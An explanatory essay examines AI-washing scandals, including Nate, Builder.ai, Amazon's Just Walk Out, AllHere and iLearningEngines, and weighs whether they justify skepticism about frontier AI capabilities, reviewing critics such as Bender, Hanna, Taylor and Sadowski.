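# Whether AI-washing scandals justify skepticism of frontier AI capabilities

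## What AI washing is and what people conclude from it

AI washing means claiming that a product or company uses artificial intelligence (AI) when it does not, or that its AI is more capable than it is. Some companies have sold the work of hidden human staff as AI, and others have labeled ordinary software as AI. Journalists, researchers and regulators have exposed enough of these cases since the late 2010s that some people conclude that AI in general is hype, including the most powerful models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Whether the scandals support that conclusion depends partly on what counts as AI washing, and people now use the term for several different things.

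### Where the term comes from

The term "AI washing" has been in use since at least 2017, although many accounts date it to 2019. In a July 2017 press release, the technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2017) used it to complain that many vendors were applying the AI label too indiscriminately. More than 1,000 vendors then described themselves as AI vendors or said their products used AI. They did so because interest in AI was growing, as Gartner could see from searches on its own site. "Artificial intelligence" was not among the site's hundred most common search terms in January 2016, but by May 2017 it ranked seventh.

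Gartner modelled the term "AI washing" on greenwashing, a word from the 1980s for companies that exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, argues that both practices exploit the fact that a company knows what it does while outsiders find it hard to check. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot about how 'AI washing' became...*, thinks AI claims are currently harder to check than environmental ones. Companies can at least report carbon emissions by a common method and pay certified outsiders to verify them, whereas AI audits differ so much in rigour and method that nobody can compare their results. Dhanorkar also defines AI washing more loosely, as overselling the benefits of AI while glossing over the risks. A company with excellent AI could do that, so it is a different accusation from faking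 the AI.

By 2019 the term had reached general business news. Axios's *The dangers of "AI washing"* (2019) applied it to products that ran on simple statistics or hidden human workers. Its main example was Engineer.ai, which had raised nearly $30 million to automate app design and, Axios reported, was secretly using human developers overseas. Frank Chen, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told Axios that investing in a supposed AI start-up now took detective skills.

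Those early critics took it for granted that the technology itself was genuine. Gartner complained that the hype obscured AI's real benefits, and Axios worried that inflated expectations would undermine public trust and set the field up for a backlash.

### The MMC survey of 2019

The often-repeated statistic that 40% of Europe's AI start-ups have no AI comes from *The State of AI 2019* (2019), a report by the London venture capital firm MMC Ventures. MMC individually reviewed 2,830 "purported AI startups" in 13 European countries and found evidence that AI was material to what the company offered in 1,580 of them. The report gives this share as "approximately 60%", but it is 56%. MMC therefore found no such evidence for 1,250 companies, which is 44% rather than 40%.

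*Many of Europe's artificial intelligence start-ups have no AI*, a Financial Times story carried by the Irish Times, opened by stating that two-fifths of these start-ups did not use any AI programs in their products. That is too strong. MMC had asked whether AI was material to each company's offer, and a start-up with a minor machine-learning feature could fail that test. The reviewers also worked from public information and interviews with executives, and finding no evidence of AI in those sources does not establish that a company used none.

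The figure also doesn't show how many companies lied. HEC Paris, a business school, reported that according to MMC's head of research, David Kelnar, third-party analytics websites had often assigned the AI label, and many of the companies did not actively advertise themselves that way. But they had little reason to correct the mistake, because the median funding round in 2018 was about 15% larger for an AI start-up than for other software start-ups. Some cases were ambiguous. Skyscape, a London firm that analysed rooftops to find unused space, stated on its website that it "uses AI", but its chief executive told the Financial Times that it was still gathering the data that would allow it to use AI later.

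So the survey is decent evidence that the AI label was much more common than the technology among young European software companies in 2018. But it is dated, since MMC finished it more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and it covered start-ups selling to businesses and consumers, not the few laboratories that train the largest models.

### What people now call AI washing

Elsayed sorts AI washing into six types, ranging from entirely made-up claims to ethics pledges with no policy behind them. In everyday usage, the term is less precise and covers more.

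The plainest case is a product with no AI in it, where people do the work and the company tells customers that a machine does. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed to such companies in an interview with IEEE Spectrum (2019). The most common later examples are the shopping app Nate and Builder.ai, formerly Engineer.ai.

Overstated autonomy is harder to judge, because the product does contain AI but needs more human help than its seller admits. Elsayed gives the example of a company that advertises a service as fully autonomous and 99% accurate when it has people in the loop. Human help alone doesn't prove deceit. Andrew Ng, the founder of Landing.ai, told Axios that many AI systems need a good deal of hand-holding at first, and that problems arise when someone underestimates how hard it will be to automate further or misrepresents how much is automatic now. Judging such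 an accusation therefore requires knowing how much of the work the machine was doing when the company made the claim.

Another form of AI washing is relabelling ordinary software as AI. Whether the label is false depends on what "AI" means, which nobody has settled. Elsayed treats a rules-based workflow sold as AI-powered as a fictitious claim, but MMC's report on start-ups described rules-based programs as a basic form of AI that has existed since the 1950s. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies. If Bender is right, it makes more sense to ask what the seller led the buyer to expect, and whether the software did it, than to ask whether the software is "really" AI.

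A fourth use concerns a company's name and share price. The standard recent example is Allbirds, a maker of wool sneakers that was once worth $4 billion. At the beginning of April 2026, it sold itself to a brand management company for $39 million, as Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune. Two weeks later, it announced that it would move into computing power for AI under the name NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day, to $16.99, according to CBS News. In June it became Smartbird, its second new name in two months, as SGI Europe noted, and it doubled its financing facility to $100 million. In the press release, Smartbird (2026) called itself "an AI infrastructure provider" but disclosed further down that it was still designing its first computer clusters. Constantin (2026) reported in *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* that the company had no customers or data centres yet.

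It is unclear whether this case belongs with the others. A company may change its business, and the retail analyst Neil Saunders told CBS News that demand for AI computing power exists, though he doubted that the former shoemaker had any expertise in supplying it. The description of a going concern in the June release is open to criticism. The April jump in the share price, which made the company notorious, mainly shows what investors would pay for a connection with AI. CBS News compared it to the late 1990s, when shares soared after companies announced a move online. The jump has no bearing on how good any AI model is, since the company was proposing to rent out machines, not build a model.

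In 2026 people also began to call it AI washing when employers blamed AI for layoffs they had made for other reasons, such as cutting costs. These employers are making a claim about AI's effect on work rather than about a product, so no buyer is misled about what they are getting. An employer might use very good AI and still be untruthful about why it dismissed people. Checking its explanation would require looking at its sales, its costs and who does the work now. Inspecting its software would reveal very little about its reasons.

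### Frontier models, and four senses of "it works"

None of the companies in these cases makes a frontier model, which is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each frontier model is a very large neural network, a program that gets its behaviour from training on enormous quantities of text, code and images instead of from rules written by programmers. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, find a fault in a program or work on a mathematical proof without anyone rebuilding it for each job. Training one is so expensive that only a few developers do it. The best-known models are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, and Meta and several Chinese companies also compete. These models are generative AI, which produces text, code or images, as opposed to predictive AI, which forecasts things like a job applicant's performance.

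Many other companies pay to use a frontier model inside their own products, which makes scandals harder to interpret. A bad product can contain an excellent model. A seller can also use human labour to fake something that a model of the time could have done, or that a model could do a year later.

When people argue about whether AI "works", they may mean any of four things. Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does it. A working product needs enough of both, and everything around the model must also function, including the data it draws on, its connections to other systems, and the staff who act on its output. Economic benefit is a separate question of whether anyone is better off after paying for the product.

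*Why businesses lie about AI* (Doctorow, 2026) includes a story that illustrates the differences between capability, reliability, product quality and business benefit. Nikhil Suresh, a technology consultant, reported a car fault to a Mitsubishi chatbot. It had a natural-sounding voice, politely took down all the details and promised a call back, but the call never came. Suresh decided not to buy a Mitsubishi. The chatbot was evidently capable of holding the conversation, though one call isn't enough to tell how reliably it can do so. It failed as a product because nothing happened after the conversation. The benefit to Mitsubishi was negative, although Suresh is certain that the company logged the call as a success.

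Most of Doctorow's essay is about AI products and their benefits. He relays Suresh's report that his firm has seen no successful AI project at a large company in a year and a half, and that executives keep quiet about this because they could lose their jobs for admitting it. Doctorow concludes that the evidence for AI "changing everything" is thin, and that if a country lost all its chatbots tomorrow, nothing much would change. Suresh's stories are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them, and one consultancy's clients are not a random sample of businesses. Even a reader who accepts the whole account could remain quite uncertain how capable the models are, because Suresh's own diagnosis is that most of these companies are very bad at running software projects, which would make a project fail almost regardless of what the model could do. For the same reason, a model's high score on a difficult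 test would not refute Suresh.

### Three conclusions people draw

People who have read about a few exposures come away with beliefs of very different sizes, and it helps to give these separate names.

- The narrow conclusion is that the scandals justify distrust of the exposed seller and of unverified claims by similar sellers.
- The middle conclusion is that the scandals justify discounting what frontier developers say about their own models.
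- The broad conclusion is that the scandals justify believing that frontier AI capabilities are mostly hype.

An exposed case of AI washing is direct evidence for the narrow conclusion. It shows that one seller deceived people, and other sellers with the same funding incentives, whose claims are equally hard for customers to check, may well be doing the same. The middle conclusion is about different companies, so a scandal supports it only if frontier developers resemble the exposed seller in the relevant ways. The most useful evidence would be about the developers themselves, such as whether their earlier statements proved accurate.

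The broad conclusion is about the models, so anyone's honesty bears on it only to the extent that belief in the models rests on their developers' word. Someone could therefore accept the middle conclusion and reject the broad one, for instance by holding that a developer exaggerates the abilities of a very capable model. Doctorow's claim that AI has changed little is about benefit, though a reader could easily mistake it for the broad conclusion.

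Few people would dispute the narrow conclusion. They disagree about how far evidence about the sellers who were caught supports the middle or broad conclusion, and about what other evidence on frontier models is available to someone who won't rely on the developers' claims.

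## Establishing what a scandal exposed

A scandal can support the narrow, middle or broad conclusion only through the particular thing that turned out to be false, and a headline may not identify it correctly. "AI company was a fraud" can mean that people secretly did a machine's work. It can also mean that the company invented its customers, or that a rumour outran the facts. Six questions help to tell which:

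1. What exactly did the company claim?
2. What did anyone find to be untrue?
3. Who found it, and how do they know?
4. What task was the AI supposed to do?
5. In which years?
6. Was the false part the technology or the accounts?

Discovering that a person did work credited to an AI doesn't establish that an AI couldn't have done it. In early 2024, a comedy special circulated that was supposedly produced by an AI trained on the routines of the late comedian George Carlin. After Carlin's estate threatened to sue, one of the creators admitted through a spokesperson that a person had written the jokes, according to Scientific American's *A Brief History of Automatons That Were Actually People*. This doesn't show whether a language model of the time could have written them.

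The date of a scandal matters because software improves. The same article mentions X.ai, which offered an automated assistant for scheduling meetings by email. Bloomberg reported in 2016 that human trainers were reviewing almost every incoming message. That was useful evidence about scheduling software in 2016, but chatbots now routinely read emails and propose meeting times.

Several of the best-known cases rest on indictments. In the United States, an indictment is a formal accusation that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecutors' side. The defendant is presumed innocent until convicted. But prosecutors can compel companies to hand over documents, and they expect to have to prove what they allege, so an indictment deserves more weight than a rumour. A news report that rests on one unnamed person is weaker evidence than an indictment, and a social media post with no source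 is weaker still.

### Nate

Nate is the clearest case in which prosecutors say the technology was missing. Albert Saniger founded the company in about 2018 to simplify online shopping. A customer who wanted a pair of sneakers from a retailer's website would tap "buy" in the Nate app, and AI would supposedly choose the right size, enter the billing and shipping details and confirm the order. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's April 2025 press release, *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger told investors that Nate could "transact online without human intervention", except in a few "edge cases" where the AI failed.

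Prosecutors allege that the app's real automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Saniger allegedly told employees to keep the rate secret and restricted access to the internal dashboard that displayed it, calling the data a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million from investors, partly because of what he had told them about the AI.

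Even by the prosecutors' account, Nate had some AI. Saniger had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but it could never complete purchases consistently. In the autumn of 2021, as the holiday season approached, he had his engineers build bots to handle some of the orders, although he had repeatedly assured people that Nate did not use what he called "dumb bots". From then on, software completed some purchases, but it was not the AI that investors thought they were paying for.

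Customers could get their sneakers whether a person or a program placed the order. The alleged lie mattered to investors because a company that pays someone to type in each order cannot grow as cheaply as one that runs a program. A demonstration of the app would not have revealed the problem, since the purchase would have gone through.

Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has filed a parallel civil case. He pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). There appears to have been no verdict in 2026, so the charges remain allegations. If they are true, they show that one start-up's system could not shop unaided across the web in about 2021. That was before ChatGPT, and the case includes no test of later models.

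### Builder.ai

Builder.ai has faced three separate accusations, which people tend to confuse. The first came in 2019, when the company was still called Engineer.ai. The Wall Street Journal reported that human engineers were doing most of the coding that AI was supposed to automate, according to DealStreetAsia's *Builder.ai faked revenue with India's VerSe Innovation through round-tripping*. That accusation was about the technology, and later corrections to other parts of the story do not refute it.

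By 2021 the company was advertising an assistant called Natasha and was somewhat more open about the people involved. Customers would describe an idea, and Natasha and its "network of geeks" would build the app from reusable parts. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, the company announced a code generator under the same brand, Natasha CodeGen, and demonstrated it in videos the following April.

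In 2025 Builder.ai went bust, and an accusation spread that it had "faked AI" with 700 engineers in India. Mashable, MSN and India's Business Standard ran similar headlines. The Financial Times traced the claim to one post on X by a self-proclaimed crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting. Linas Beliūnas, who writes a finance newsletter, had shared it with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and many publications had quoted it.

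Gergely Orosz was among those who had repeated the claim. After interviewing several former employees, he withdrew it in *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, published in his newsletter for software engineers, The Pragmatic Engineer. They told him that about 15 engineers had built the code generator, most of them in Britain and around three in India. The program used a language model, either OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, to plan each task. It then wrote tests, generated the code, and submitted the code for review only if it passed the tests. The team tested each new model on its own set of coding problems and used whichever model did best.

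Hundreds of programmers did exist, but they worked on the bespoke software that Builder.ai also sold. There were between 500 and 1,000 of them, employed by outsourcing firms in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere. Orosz thinks the number 700 probably came from this.

He also pointed out that a programmer who takes 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request would not pass for a machine. If the managers had offered a bonus for answering within three minutes and let staff use any tool, staff in 2024 would have given the request to a language model, so hiring 700 people to imitate an AI would have been slower and more expensive than using one. This argument doesn't apply to 2019, when no available language model could have built a customer's app, so the Wall Street Journal's older report is much easier to believe than the viral one.

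Orosz's correction relies on sources who fear that the viral story will damage their careers, so they have a reason to speak well of what they built. He reports that the system felt about as capable as Devin and Factory, two AI coding products, but gives no test results. The demonstration video has a cut while the code is being generated, which might look suspicious, but former engineers told him that the program simply took a few minutes to run.

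More importantly, he gives no figure for how much of the code in customers' apps came from the generator. Builder.ai was working on more than 500 client apps in 2024. Yash Mittal, a former associate product director, called the external programmers the main bottleneck in expanding the business and described a nearly two-year struggle against fraud among them. Some had billed for eight hours after working fewer. So the company evidently relied on people for much of its programming. It's fair to say that its AI was real, but also to doubt how much it contributed to the finished apps.

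The accusation that brought Builder.ai down was about its revenue. The Financial Times, which Orosz quotes, reported that the company had given its auditor provisional accounts that cut its 2024 revenue estimate from $220 million to about $55 million and its 2023 sales from $180 million to roughly $45 million, a reduction of about three-quarters in each year. Lenders seized the company's remaining funds, and no new investor would replace that money.

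Bloomberg described one way Builder.ai may have inflated its sales. According to DealStreetAsia's summary, the company and the Indian media company VerSe Innovation allegedly billed each other for similar amounts between 2021 and 2024 without exchanging any products or services. An independent audit put 2024 revenue at around $50 million, close to the restated figure. By then the investors had replaced the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, as chief executive. Bloomberg Law's *'Entrepreneur of the Year' Brings First Big Bust to the AI Boom* (2025) reports that they had begun to suspect him of inflating figures. The evidence in these reports comes from unnamed people and internal documents and has not been tested at trial. But the revised figures came from the company itself, which had little to gain by understating its sales to its own auditor.

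### Amazon's Just Walk Out

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for shops without checkouts. Cameras and weight sensors track what each customer takes from the shelves, and software calculates the bill. In an April 2024 post, Amazon credited "computer vision, sensor fusion, and generative AI" for this and its other checkout-free technologies.

The technology news site The Information had reported in 2023 that people were doing much of the checking. An anonymous source who had worked on the system said there were as many as 700 human reviews for every 1,000 sales. The same report said that a team in India, which once numbered over 1,000 people, was training the model and checking some sales by hand. The reporter who broke the story, quoted by Retail Insight Network, dated the 700 figure to mid-May 2022 and said Amazon's internal target was 20 to 50 reviews per 1,000 sales. If so, the system needed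 at least 14 times as many human reviews as Amazon wanted.

The figure counts reviews, so it doesn't show that people checked 70% of sales. One shopping trip could need several reviews, for instance if the cameras lost track of three different items. If the sales that needed checking took two reviews each on average, 700 reviews per 1,000 sales would mean that people checked 350 of those sales, or 35%. At three reviews each, the share would be about 23%. It could be as high as 70% only if no sale was reviewed more than once.

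Amazon disputes the account. An executive interviewed in Axios' *Amazon pushes back on perception of Just Walk Out* (2024) called the idea of reviewers in India watching live shoppers "completely not true". He said workers there watched some videos afterwards to teach the software to label actions and products. He put their number at "way less than 1,000" and said they helped in "a small percentage of cases". Another executive, Dilip Kumar, argued in the company's post that human reviewers are common in any AI system where accuracy matters.

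These statements respond to a cruder claim than the one The Information published. Its source described reviews of sales, which could easily happen after the customer had left. Amazon also told Scientific American that it "can't disclose numbers", so outsiders have only one figure, from an anonymous source, and a denial that gives no figure. The figure and the denial could both be roughly right, since the source described 2022 and the executives spoke two years later. The safest reading is that the system relied heavily on people in 2022 and that nobody outside Amazon knows how much this has changed.

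Some coverage also overstated Amazon's retreat from Just Walk Out. In April 2024, Amazon announced that it was removing the technology from its US grocery stores (Del Rey, 2024, *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*). Amazon was moving it towards smaller shops where customers pick up a few things, according to the company's statement in *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*. Retail Insight Network, however, reported that Amazon had dropped the technology because labelling the data took too much labour for too little improvement. Labour costs may have contributed to the withdrawal from grocery stores, but when Amazon decided in January 2026 to close its own Go and Fresh stores, Just Walk Out was running in more than 360 locations belonging to other businesses.

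The software has changed as well. The older version analysed a shopper's movements, then what they picked up, then how many of each item. Amazon has since introduced a model that processes the sensor data with a transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. The 2022 figure therefore applies to an earlier system, and to a task (tracking groceries by camera) that nobody uses to measure a general-purpose model.

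This case doesn't fit neatly under either technology or accounts. The shops let people leave without queuing, as Amazon promised. People still dispute how much of the process was automatic and whether Amazon should have been more open about it.

### AllHere and iLearningEngines

In some of the best-known AI fraud cases, the prosecutors' complaint has little to do with AI. In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Joanna Smith-Griffin, the founder of AllHere, which made chatbots for schools, with defrauding investors of nearly $10 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024) quotes the US attorney accusing her of doing so by "inflating the company's financials".

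In the spring of 2021, Smith-Griffin allegedly told investors that AllHere had brought in about $3.7 million the year before, including money from contracts with the New York City and Atlanta school districts. Prosecutors say the true figure was $11,000 and those contracts did not exist (Keierleber, 2024, *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors*). They also accuse her of setting up a fake email address for a real financial consultant and using it to send investors false information (Fittes, 2024, *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*).

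AllHere also had a real customer, the Los Angeles school district, which agreed to pay $6 million for a chatbot named Ed. The district introduced Ed in March 2024 and paused it after the company ran out of money that summer. The chatbot may have been poor. A former employee told the education news site The 74 that AllHere had struggled to produce a "proper product" and had cut corners on student privacy. But that is one person's account, and the alleged lies about revenue began more than three years before Ed existed. A conviction would establish that Smith-Griffin deceived investors about sales, but not whether the chatbot was any good.

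Smith-Griffin pleaded not guilty in December 2024, according to Inner City Press (2024). NBC News' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns, months after FBI raid* (2026) reported that the case was still ongoing in June 2026. The superintendent who had promoted Ed resigned that month, four months after the FBI searched his home and the district's headquarters. Associated Press' *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search* (2026) reported that the investigation appeared to relate to the AllHere contract, but that the authorities had not said what they were investigating. The search is not evidence about the software.

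The alleged fraud at iLearningEngines was much larger. The company sold what it called an "out-of-the-box AI platform" for workplace training, and joined the Nasdaq in April 2024 under the ticker AILE. It told investors that it had 2023 revenue of about $421 million, more than 1,000 business customers and some 4.4 million licensed users. On April 17, 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed an indictment of its former chief executive, Harish Chidambaran, and its former finance chief, Farhan Naqvi. The prosecutors allege that at least 90% of the reported revenue was fabricated, which would leave no more than about $42 million.

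*DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains the alleged method. iLearningEngines signed contracts with supposed customers, many of them shell companies controlled by employees, friends or relatives. It then sent investors' and lenders' money to these customers, who sent it back as if they were paying for software. Accountants call this round-tripping, and a company selling any product could do it. In August 2024, an investment research firm accused iLearningEngines of inventing customers. The share price fell by more than half, and the company filed for bankruptcy that December.

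The Justice Department nevertheless presented the case as one about AI. In a press release that Debevoise quotes, it accused the two men of exploiting excitement over the AI boom and said "the truly artificial part" of their story was the customers and revenues. Debevoise concluded that the charged conduct "did not itself concern AI", but anyone who counts AI scandals from press releases will still include this case.

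The charges are recent, and the defendants' lawyers did not immediately respond when Insurance Journal (2026) reported the arrests. Three weeks before the indictment became public, Miller & Chevalier (2026), Chidambaran's law firm, announced that a federal court had dismissed an investors' lawsuit over the same company's revenue reporting. The court found that the investors had not adequately alleged false statements or the knowledge of wrongdoing that securities law requires. The ruling concerned the investors' complaint, and prosecutors have different evidence and must meet a different test, but it is still a good reason not to treat the indictment as proof.

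In a similar case, the founder of SKAEL, another AI start-up, raised over $40 million while allegedly misrepresenting its revenue and sales, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*.

Invented sales are some evidence about the quality of a product. If iLearningEngines had to fabricate nine-tenths of its revenue, few real customers wanted its software at the asking price, possibly because the software wasn't much good. But young companies also fail to sell good software, and a lack of buyers for one training platform is very indirect evidence about anyone else's AI.

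### The cases compared

No one in these cases gave a frontier model a task and found that it couldn't do it. Nate's system and the 2022 version of Just Walk Out were specialised products from before ChatGPT. The charges over AllHere and iLearningEngines are about money. Builder.ai comes closest, because its code generator ran on GPT and Claude, which were frontier models in 2024. The people who built the generator thought it worked well. Their opinion can't replace a test, but it gives little reason to think the generator failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much stronger models.

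Retellings exaggerated both the Builder.ai and Just Walk Out stories, making each system look less automated than the evidence showed. They turned Builder.ai's outsourced programmers into people posing as AI, and Just Walk Out's reviews of past sales into live monitoring of shoppers. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern, but they justify tracing a striking number back to whoever first published it and checking what it counted.

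Builder.ai has three rows in the table because each accusation against it has different answers.

| Case | Claim | Finding | Who found it | Task and period | What was false or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | AI makes purchases "without human intervention" | Automation rate effectively zero; contractors in the Philippines | Federal prosecutors (alleged; not-guilty plea) | Online checkout, about 2018–2021 | Technology |
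| Builder.ai, 2019 report | AI automates app development | People did most of the coding | Wall Street Journal | Building apps, 2019 | Technology |
| Builder.ai, viral story | AI generates code | 700 engineers posed as the AI: untrue | One X post; Orosz corrected it after interviewing former staff | Generating code, 2024 | The scandal story |
| Builder.ai, collapse | 2024 revenue of $220 million | About $55 million | The company's provisional accounts, via the Financial Times | None; 2023–2024 revenue | Accounts |
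| Just Walk Out | Cameras, sensors and AI replace the checkout | About 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales | One anonymous source; Amazon disputes it | Tracking groceries, 2022 | Degree of automation |
| AllHere | $3.7 million in revenue in 2020 | $11,000 | Federal prosecutors (alleged; not-guilty plea) | None; 2020 revenue | Accounts |
| iLearningEngines | $421 million in revenue in 2023 | At least 90% fabricated | Federal prosecutors (alleged) | None; 2023 revenue | Accounts |

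## Examining the arguments critics build on the scandals

None of the scandals included a test of a frontier model, so anyone who cites them as grounds for doubting AI in general needs a further premise. Critics have offered several: that the AI industry works by deceit, that machines routinely get the credit for people's labour, that "AI" is itself a sales term, and that one fake product shows that the others are fake too. Few of the best-known critics doubt AI that broadly, although the titles of their books and essays can suggest they do.

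### Deceit as part of the business

*AI Scams Are the Point*, published in The New Republic in November 2024, reviews *AI Snake Oil* (2024) by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The book is meant to help people tell AI that works from AI that doesn't. The reviewer thinks this misses the point, because deceit is a feature of AI that better-informed buyers could not remove.

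The argument depends on what the buyers want. A police department that already means to patrol certain neighbourhoods can use crime-prediction software to justify doing so whether or not the predictions are accurate. The reviewer thinks border agencies and armies buy AI for similar reasons. Exposing a bad product won't put off a customer who never needed it to work, so companies will keep selling bad products. On this account the problem is as old as the field. The US Navy paid for the first Perceptron machine, an early neural network, in 1958, and the CIA later used it to look for military targets. The reviewer also accuses today's leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, of sharing research only when it helps their publicity or their profits.

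This explains fairly well how useless software survives, but it depends on nobody checking the results. If a program labels a defendant high-risk and a judge keeps him in jail, no one will ever learn what he would have done if released. A programmer who asks a model for code can run it and often find out within minutes whether it works. Customers who can check results this way are much harder to keep deceiving. Military funding isn't a sign of weak technology either, since the Pentagon also helped fund the early internet.

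The review supports the narrow conclusion. Its charge of selective publication, if true, also supports the middle one, because outsiders would mostly see flattering results. But the reviewer does not draw the broad conclusion, and is more interested in who controls AI and what they use it for. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues more bluntly that calling something hype is a technical claim, whereas the real problem is the political projects that AI serves, which would survive without the hype. Someone with that view could believe everything OpenAI says about its models and object to them just as strongly.

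### Workers behind the machine

Astra Taylor, a writer and filmmaker, proposed the word "fauxtomation" in *The Automation Charade* (2018), an essay for Logic magazine. Her main example is the self-service kiosks at McDonald's. Ed Rensi, a former chief executive of the company, had warned that a $15 minimum wage would make restaurants replace staff with machines, and he later cited the kiosks as proof. Taylor watched the promotional video and saw that people were still doing the work. Employees carried meals to the tables, and customers entered their own orders without pay. She thinks employers exaggerate automation because it helps them tell workers that they are replaceable.

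Jathan Sadowski, a researcher at Monash University, made a related argument the same year in Real Life's *Potemkin AI*. He took the name from the fake villages that a Russian minister built to impress Catherine the Great. Potemkin AI goes further than keeping an algorithm secret, because the company gives outsiders a false account of how its system works. He insists that the practice is not confined to "a few bad actors". His examples include Facebook's assistant M, which relied on people until Facebook closed it, and surveillance in Chinese cities, where teams still sorted photographs by hand in systems that police hoped AI would one day run. He argues that the pretence served the police anyway, because people who believe a tireless machine is watching them will behave accordingly.

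These essays make the serious point that anyone who judges a technology by its output will overrate its capabilities if people secretly do part of the work. *The Automation Charade* argues directly that people who never ask how a service works give automation too much credit and come to think machines are smarter than they are. Critics keep finding new examples. *AI's AURA* (Vora and Atanasoski, 2026) opens with a Tesla event in October 2024 where humanoid robots served drinks and mingled with the guests while people helped operate them remotely.

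The best reply is that people do their work at different stages in the two cases. Nate's contractors allegedly handled each purchase as the order came in, so the app could do nothing without them. Frontier models also depend on human labour, but much of it comes earlier, when workers write, label and grade training material. That labour can be grim. Many firms recruit prisoners and people in refugee camps to do it, according to a passage from Narayanan and Kapoor's book quoted in The New Republic. This is a strong complaint about how companies build the models, but the finished model produces its answers itself. Anyone can download certain language models and run them on a computer with no internet connection, where no hidden worker could be typing the replies.

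Sadowski also begins with the Mechanical Turk, which shows that a fake is weak evidence about what later machines will be able to do. In 1770 Wolfgang von Kempelen presented it as a chess-playing machine, though a human player was hidden in its cabinet. People were right to doubt it, since no machine of the time could play chess. But anyone who concluded that chess required a person would have been proved wrong in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

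Neither writer draws the broad conclusion. Taylor calls automation "both a reality and an ideology" and accepts that remarkable technological changes are under way. Sadowski writes that the problem isn't necessarily that AI doesn't work, and blames the aims of those who fund it. Their argument supports the narrow conclusion and partly supports the middle one, since it is reasonable to ask whether people helped with any demonstration, including a frontier developer's. But both wrote four years before ChatGPT. Sadowski could then describe even dull online piecework, such as tagging pictures, as too hard for machines, but machines can now tag pictures.

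### "AI" as a sales term

In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna come closer to the broad conclusion than any of the other critics. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna is a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team. They call artificial intelligence "a con", by which they mean the whole business of selling it, not just the start-ups that got caught.

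Their case begins with the word. People who sell software call it AI, they argue, when they will profit from having others think it resembles a human. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but nobody markets them as AI. Bender and Hanna would rather talk about automation and ask exactly what a given system automates. They sort the products into five groups:

- making decisions about people, such as who gets bail or a loan
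- classifying things, such as faces in photographs
- recommending things, such as films
- transcribing and translating
- generating text and images

When different technologies are all called AI, the success of one can lead people to trust the others. A welfare office might trust software that decides who receives benefits because its staff have been impressed by a chatbot, though the two have almost nothing in common.

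Bender and Hanna's point that "AI" does not name one technology is a good argument against trusting the welfare software, since a chatbot's success is not evidence about benefit decisions. By the same reasoning, the failure of an automated shopping app is not evidence about text generators, so anyone who accepts their point should also be wary of drawing conclusions about "AI" from any single scandal.

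Their doubts about chatbots have a different basis. In an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender explained that a language model represents which pieces of words tend to go together in the text used to build it. It can therefore produce text that looks like what a person might say, but it has nothing to communicate. Bender calls such a system a "stochastic parrot", meaning one that strings words together by probability without understanding them. This argument does not depend on the scandals, so it would apply even to a company that had never lied.

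Describing chatbots as next-word predictors also leaves open how much they can do. Narayanan and Kapoor describe them this way, yet they think that training gives the models internal representations of the world. Disputes about performance should be settled by testing. For example, a test can show whether a program written by a model runs, regardless of whether the model understands it.

Bender told KQED that she saw no reasonable uses for chatbots like ChatGPT, mostly for reasons other than poor performance. She objects to the harm to workers and the environment, and to what users lose. Someone who types a medical question into a traditional search engine sees a list of sources, perhaps a respected clinic, a celebrity doctor and a patients' forum. They can judge each one and might meet other patients. A chatbot blends the sources into one answer, so users lose those opportunities even if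 the answer is correct. Other critics refuse to use generative AI because of how companies treat the workers who help build it. Narayanan told VentureBeat that he respects this position, but that individual abstinence won't end exploitation and companies must change their policies.

Bender and Hanna accept some automation. In the book they approve of modern spell-checkers and of software that helps radiologists decide which parts of a scan need the most attention, because these tools have well-defined jobs and have been well tested. Bender told KQED that automatic transcription can be fine too, partly because the user can check the result.

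In 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis (with Emily Bender and Alex Hanna)*, they also defend ridicule as a way to keep big technology companies' claims in check. Their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, grew out of a livestream in which they mocked a Google researcher's hour-long blog post. Bender said the mockery also helped listeners who had felt like the only doubters at work, and who were glad to find they weren't alone.

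Ridicule is a weak way to find out what is true because it works on true claims as well as false ones. In 2015 it would have been easy to ridicule the idea that a program would soon be writing students' essays. The podcast also features the worst hype its hosts can find, so regular listeners hear an unrepresentative sample of what people say about AI. Bender and Hanna themselves recommend a more useful habit, which is to read the footnotes and see whether the sources support the claim.

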